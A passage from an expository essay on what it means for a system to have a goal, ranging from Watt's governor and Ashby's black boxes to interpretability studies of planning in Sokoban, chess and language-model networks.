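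One can reply that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the angle depends on the speed and the valve responds to the angle. But the same reasoning would apply to the float in a toilet cistern, which makes representation very common.

Baltieri and colleagues showed in 2020 that one can describe the governor as making predictions and acting to reduce its errors. The neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts that this description is possible, but argues in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) that the governor *is* a model of its surroundings from an outside observer's point of view and does not *have* one, whereas some brains may have models that they use to make inferences. He suggests that the hypothesis that a system has a model is justified if it leads to testable predictions that people would not otherwise have made. The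 governor seems to fail this test, because anyone who knows how the arms and valve move can already predict what it will do.

The internal model principle allows a more definite test. Under a heavier load, the engine needs more steam to keep the same speed, so the valve must open wider. In Watt's simple design the valve opens wider only if the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. The engine therefore settles at a slightly lower speed. An experimenter could discover from the speed alone that nothing in the governor accumulates the error. So the governor lacks the internal model that a linear controller would need to cancel a constant load completely, although it satisfies Virgo and colleagues' definition for anyone who counts a small range of speeds as good.

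None of this determines whether the governor has a goal. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires an internal model, which Conant and Ashby's critics would not grant, but denies that containing a model is enough for agency. A printed tide table accurately models the sea at a harbour but has no goal. Conversely, if Nagel was right that the governor and engine are directed towards a certain speed, they have that goal without an internal model of the load.

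## Does looking inside settle the question?

The theorems about regulators reveal only a little about what is in a sealed box. Someone could open the box, but Ashby doubted that this would get rid of black boxes. He concluded that "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes", even a bicycle, where every link between pedal and wheel seems to be in plain view. The last links are the forces that hold the particles of metal together, and nobody sees those. A child learns to ride knowing only that pushing the pedals makes the wheels go round.

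The same happens when the experimenter opens heater F. He finds a thermometer, a wire and a valve. The thermometer might contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, but he can't see what bends it. Eventually he has to stop opening parts and rely on how a part responds when he does something to it.

### What the parts can rule out

Ashby gives a good reply to this regress in his next section. If an experimenter has worked out the table for each part and knows how the parts connect, he can predict what the whole will do without knowing what the parts contain.

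Heaters F and W gave identical records as long as opening a window always lowered the temperature by three degrees. When the experimenter takes the casings off, he finds that only F's valve is wired to a thermometer in the room. He can then predict that a hot oven will affect F's heat and not W's, whatever the thermometer is made of. Looking inside therefore rules out one of the two mechanisms that the behavioural record allowed.

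Opening a box also makes testing much quicker. Suppose a box with two possible inputs contains ten parts, each with four states and two possible inputs of its own. The whole box has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, states, so its table has about 2.1 million cells, while the separate tables for the ten parts have 80 cells in total. One of the parts could still be Moore's impostor, but a limit on the number of states is easier to justify for a strip of metal than for a sealed heater.

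The goal need not belong to any one part, though. Ashby gave the example of rubber. Chemists spent years looking for what makes the rubber molecule contract before they found that a single molecule does not contract after being stretched. A rubber band shortens because its molecules jostle one another out of line. Likewise, neither the arms nor the valve of Watt's governor tends towards any particular engine speed by itself.

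### Glanville's white boxes

Ranulph Glanville, a professor of design who wrote on cybernetics, thought that an observer who opens a box only ever gets another account of it. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* (1982), he called a box white when an observer "believes that he knows" what is going on inside.

Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, explains that an observer who sends inputs and notes outputs builds up a "functional description", which records how he understands the box. The box's outputs are also inputs to him, so from the box's side he is a black box too. Together, the observer and the box form a white box, which is black to anyone watching from further out. Glanville later held that a black box has nothing inside it because it is only a principle of explanation, although Nizami notes that he also went on describing it as having a mechanism. Glanville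 (2003), in *Behaving Well*, added that it may never be possible to demonstrate a connection between a system's organisation and its observed behaviour.

Glanville was right that a wiring diagram is somebody's description and depends on what that person counts as a part. But a record of behaviour is also somebody's description, since the experimenter chooses the dials, so his argument gives no reason to trust behaviour more than structure. Descriptions can also turn out to be wrong. Anyone who believes that W has a thermometer in the room will expect it to respond to the oven, and it won't. *Pask at the Centre* (2023) allows that observers can use repetition and prediction to test a mechanism they have deduced, and compares this to ordinary scientific testing. An observer who can cut wires and swap parts can test many more predictions.

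### A chip with nothing hidden

Even complete access to the inside of a system may not produce a good description of it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip in early computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record the voltage on every wire and disable any transistor. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviour, but only started the games up and did not play them.

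Jonas and Kording first removed each transistor in turn from a simulated microprocessor, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games, which made some of them look like "Donkey Kong transistors", although none specialises in that game. Each belongs to a circuit that does something simple, such as adding two digits, which a game may or may not need while it is starting.

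Recordings of the chip's activity were no more helpful. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between areas correctly indicated that the registers, which are small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing, but this did little to explain what the chip was computing.

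An engineering student would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, passes numbers between the registers and an arithmetic unit, and fetches the next one. Jonas and Kording's methods dealt with single transistors, averages and correlations, whereas this explanation is about modules and what each one does with its inputs. The games also used many modules at once, and Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also thought it would be fairly easy to test the right structure once somebody had guessed it.

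The same transistors ran all three games, because the instructions were in memory. A perfect wiring diagram of a chip therefore wouldn't show whether a computer was playing chess to win or to lose. Someone who thinks goals depend on internal structure has to count the contents of memory as part of that structure.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

Researchers have the same access to artificial neural networks, since they can read and change every number inside. Some have learned something relevant to goals by starting with a specific guess about what a network might contain.

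Much of this work concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. A type of network called DRC learned the game from rewards alone, with no component designed to predict the effects of its moves. It solves more levels when it has to wait before moving, which suggests planning, but other mechanisms might produce the same benefit. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute.

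Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, counted a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They guessed that, for each square of the board, the network would store the direction in which it would next push a box off the square and the direction from which it would next step onto the square. To check, they trained probes, which are simple formulas for predicting such facts from a network's internal activity. Probes given the activity for a single square did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. The routes revealed by the probes usually ran from boxes to targets and became more accurate when the network had extra time.

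A probe might read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The network normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they did the same with random patterns of similar size. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route.

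| Layer altered | Walking: probe's pattern | Walking: random pattern | Pushing: probe's pattern | Pushing: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, though some worked much more often than others. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route can steer the network away from it. The gap is still big enough, especially in the third layer, to show that the network uses the information the probes read. The evidence that it *evaluates* plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples where a route runs into a problem and a better one replaces it.

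Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plans without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In one kind of channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. They classed 59 channels as storing paths. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board, cut the share of levels it solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did the same to random sets of 37 path channels, which cut it by 41.3 per cent.

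Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism from the connections between channels. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a square or so at a time. A route that hits a wall picks up negative numbers, which spread back along it and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", two equally good routes both stayed active. They found the same main components in four other separately trained networks.

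Training deducted a little reward for every step, and the network came to favour short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers in its path channels don't reflect a route's length. Short routes win because their two ends meet sooner, which ordinary play would not have revealed. Knowing this, the researchers could make the network choose the longer of two routes. Okasha would find no inner state here that represents shortness as a goal. Dennett could still say that the network prefers short routes, because that predicts its ordinary play very well.

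### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network alone picks a move after processing the position once. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

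The researchers' main method was to alter a position slightly, for instance by adding a piece, and copy the resulting activity for one square into the network while it processed the original position. If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move will land should matter more than most. Copying activity for that square in one of the later layers lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

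Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The connection is one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, and setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, while a probe on an untrained copy of the network reached only 15 per cent, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

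Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which looking ahead was likely to help, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. But this behaviour varied greatly between positions, so finding look-ahead in one puzzle is limited evidence that the network will use it in another.

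The network also does not always play the move it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025, latest version 2026) read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move and the final output did not. All the signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Yet in 97 per cent of the puzzles, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning gave a higher figure after the correct move than after the move the network played.

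Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favoured safe moves. They shifted the activity of one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Shifts in random directions had much less effect. The training procedure would have favoured the correct move in nearly all these positions, so the network had not simply learned to choose the moves that training favoured.

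An investigator who had found only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the winning move in these puzzles. It is also hard to say whether the network has the goal of winning, because it contains a good estimate of which move is more likely to win but plays a different one. Someone who saw only the moves might have attributed that choice to a lack of skill.

### A language model on a grid

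Results for language models are less clear. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests in which GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, had to cross a grid with walls to reach a goal square. The experimenters trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The probe placed the goal and the model's position roughly right but was poor at locating walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched this map. The experimenters infer that many failures came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

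This is a sensible way to separate false beliefs from missing goals, but the evidence is thin. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of the model's moves were right for the real grid and 82.5 per cent were right for the reconstructed one. The real grid therefore predicted the model's moves better, and some of the blur in the reconstruction may come from the probe rather than the model. Allowing several possible positions for the goal and the model raised the reconstructed grid's figure above the real grid's, but it also made it easier for any move to count as right.

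The experimenters also tried copying in activity from a grid with the goal or the model in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, either at the words that describe the grid or just before the answer. Replacing the activity for the whole grid in every layer is much like showing the model another grid. Nobody has yet shown that the model uses the map found by the probe to make its choices.

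Some of the behavioural tests revealed more. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The experimenters suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### Planning and having a goal

Richens and colleagues could extract a model from an agent's choices, but this did not show that the agent used it. The interventions in Sokoban and chess do show that the networks use what researchers found inside them. Block's kind of lookup table is also a poor explanation of the networks' play, because a list of stored answers would not need a route that grows and changes before the first move. An observer who can read the route can also tell where the boxes are going before they move.

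But in all of Bush and colleagues' altered levels, both routes led to a solution, so the experiment changed the network's plan but not what the plan was meant to achieve. A more direct test of its goal would be to change the network's representation of where the targets are, without changing the board, and see whether it pushes boxes to the wrong squares. This may be feasible, since Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mostly mark the positions of targets.

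Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a system that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning. Their evidence for the reasoning is very good, but it is less certain that such reasoning amounts to having a goal. A car's navigation system also plans, and finds a new route after a missed turn, but most people would say that the destination is the driver's goal. Heater F never plans, yet according to several of the views, it has a goal.

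The planning may also depend on conditions close to those of training. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied had learned on boards ten squares wide. For it to solve a level 40 squares wide, they had to make the connections that extend its routes 1.4 times as strong. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they regard it as an open question whether networks in general learn to plan.

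### What each view would need to find

More experiments like this would fill in the diagram of the network, but the five views differ on what such a diagram must show. The table compares the Sokoban network with *E. coli* swimming towards food.

| View | What a model of the inside must contain | Sokoban network | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose is a pattern of behaviour | nothing, if tests from outside reveal the pattern | has a goal | has a goal |
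| Ashby's | the full table of states, to show where the system settles | settles with boxes on targets, which its trainers chose as the goal | stays alive, within limits that a biologist specifies |
| Structural, in Okasha's version | a state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour | probably has a goal | doubtful, since its chemical tags record the recent past and not a destination |
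| Self-maintenance | parts that produce and repair one another | has no goal of its own | has a goal |
| Best description | nothing, though internal facts may improve predictions | has a goal | has a goal, if a simple one |

Okasha's proposal and the self-maintenance view give nearly opposite answers, even if their defenders agree about every connection in the network and every molecule in the cell. The path channels matter a great deal to Okasha's proposal because they connect a representation of the targets to the next move. They are irrelevant to someone who bases goals on closure of constraints, because pushing boxes onto targets does nothing to maintain the computer that runs the network. A follower of Jonas might reconsider if the network's play paid for its electricity and repairs, even though the path channels would be unchanged.
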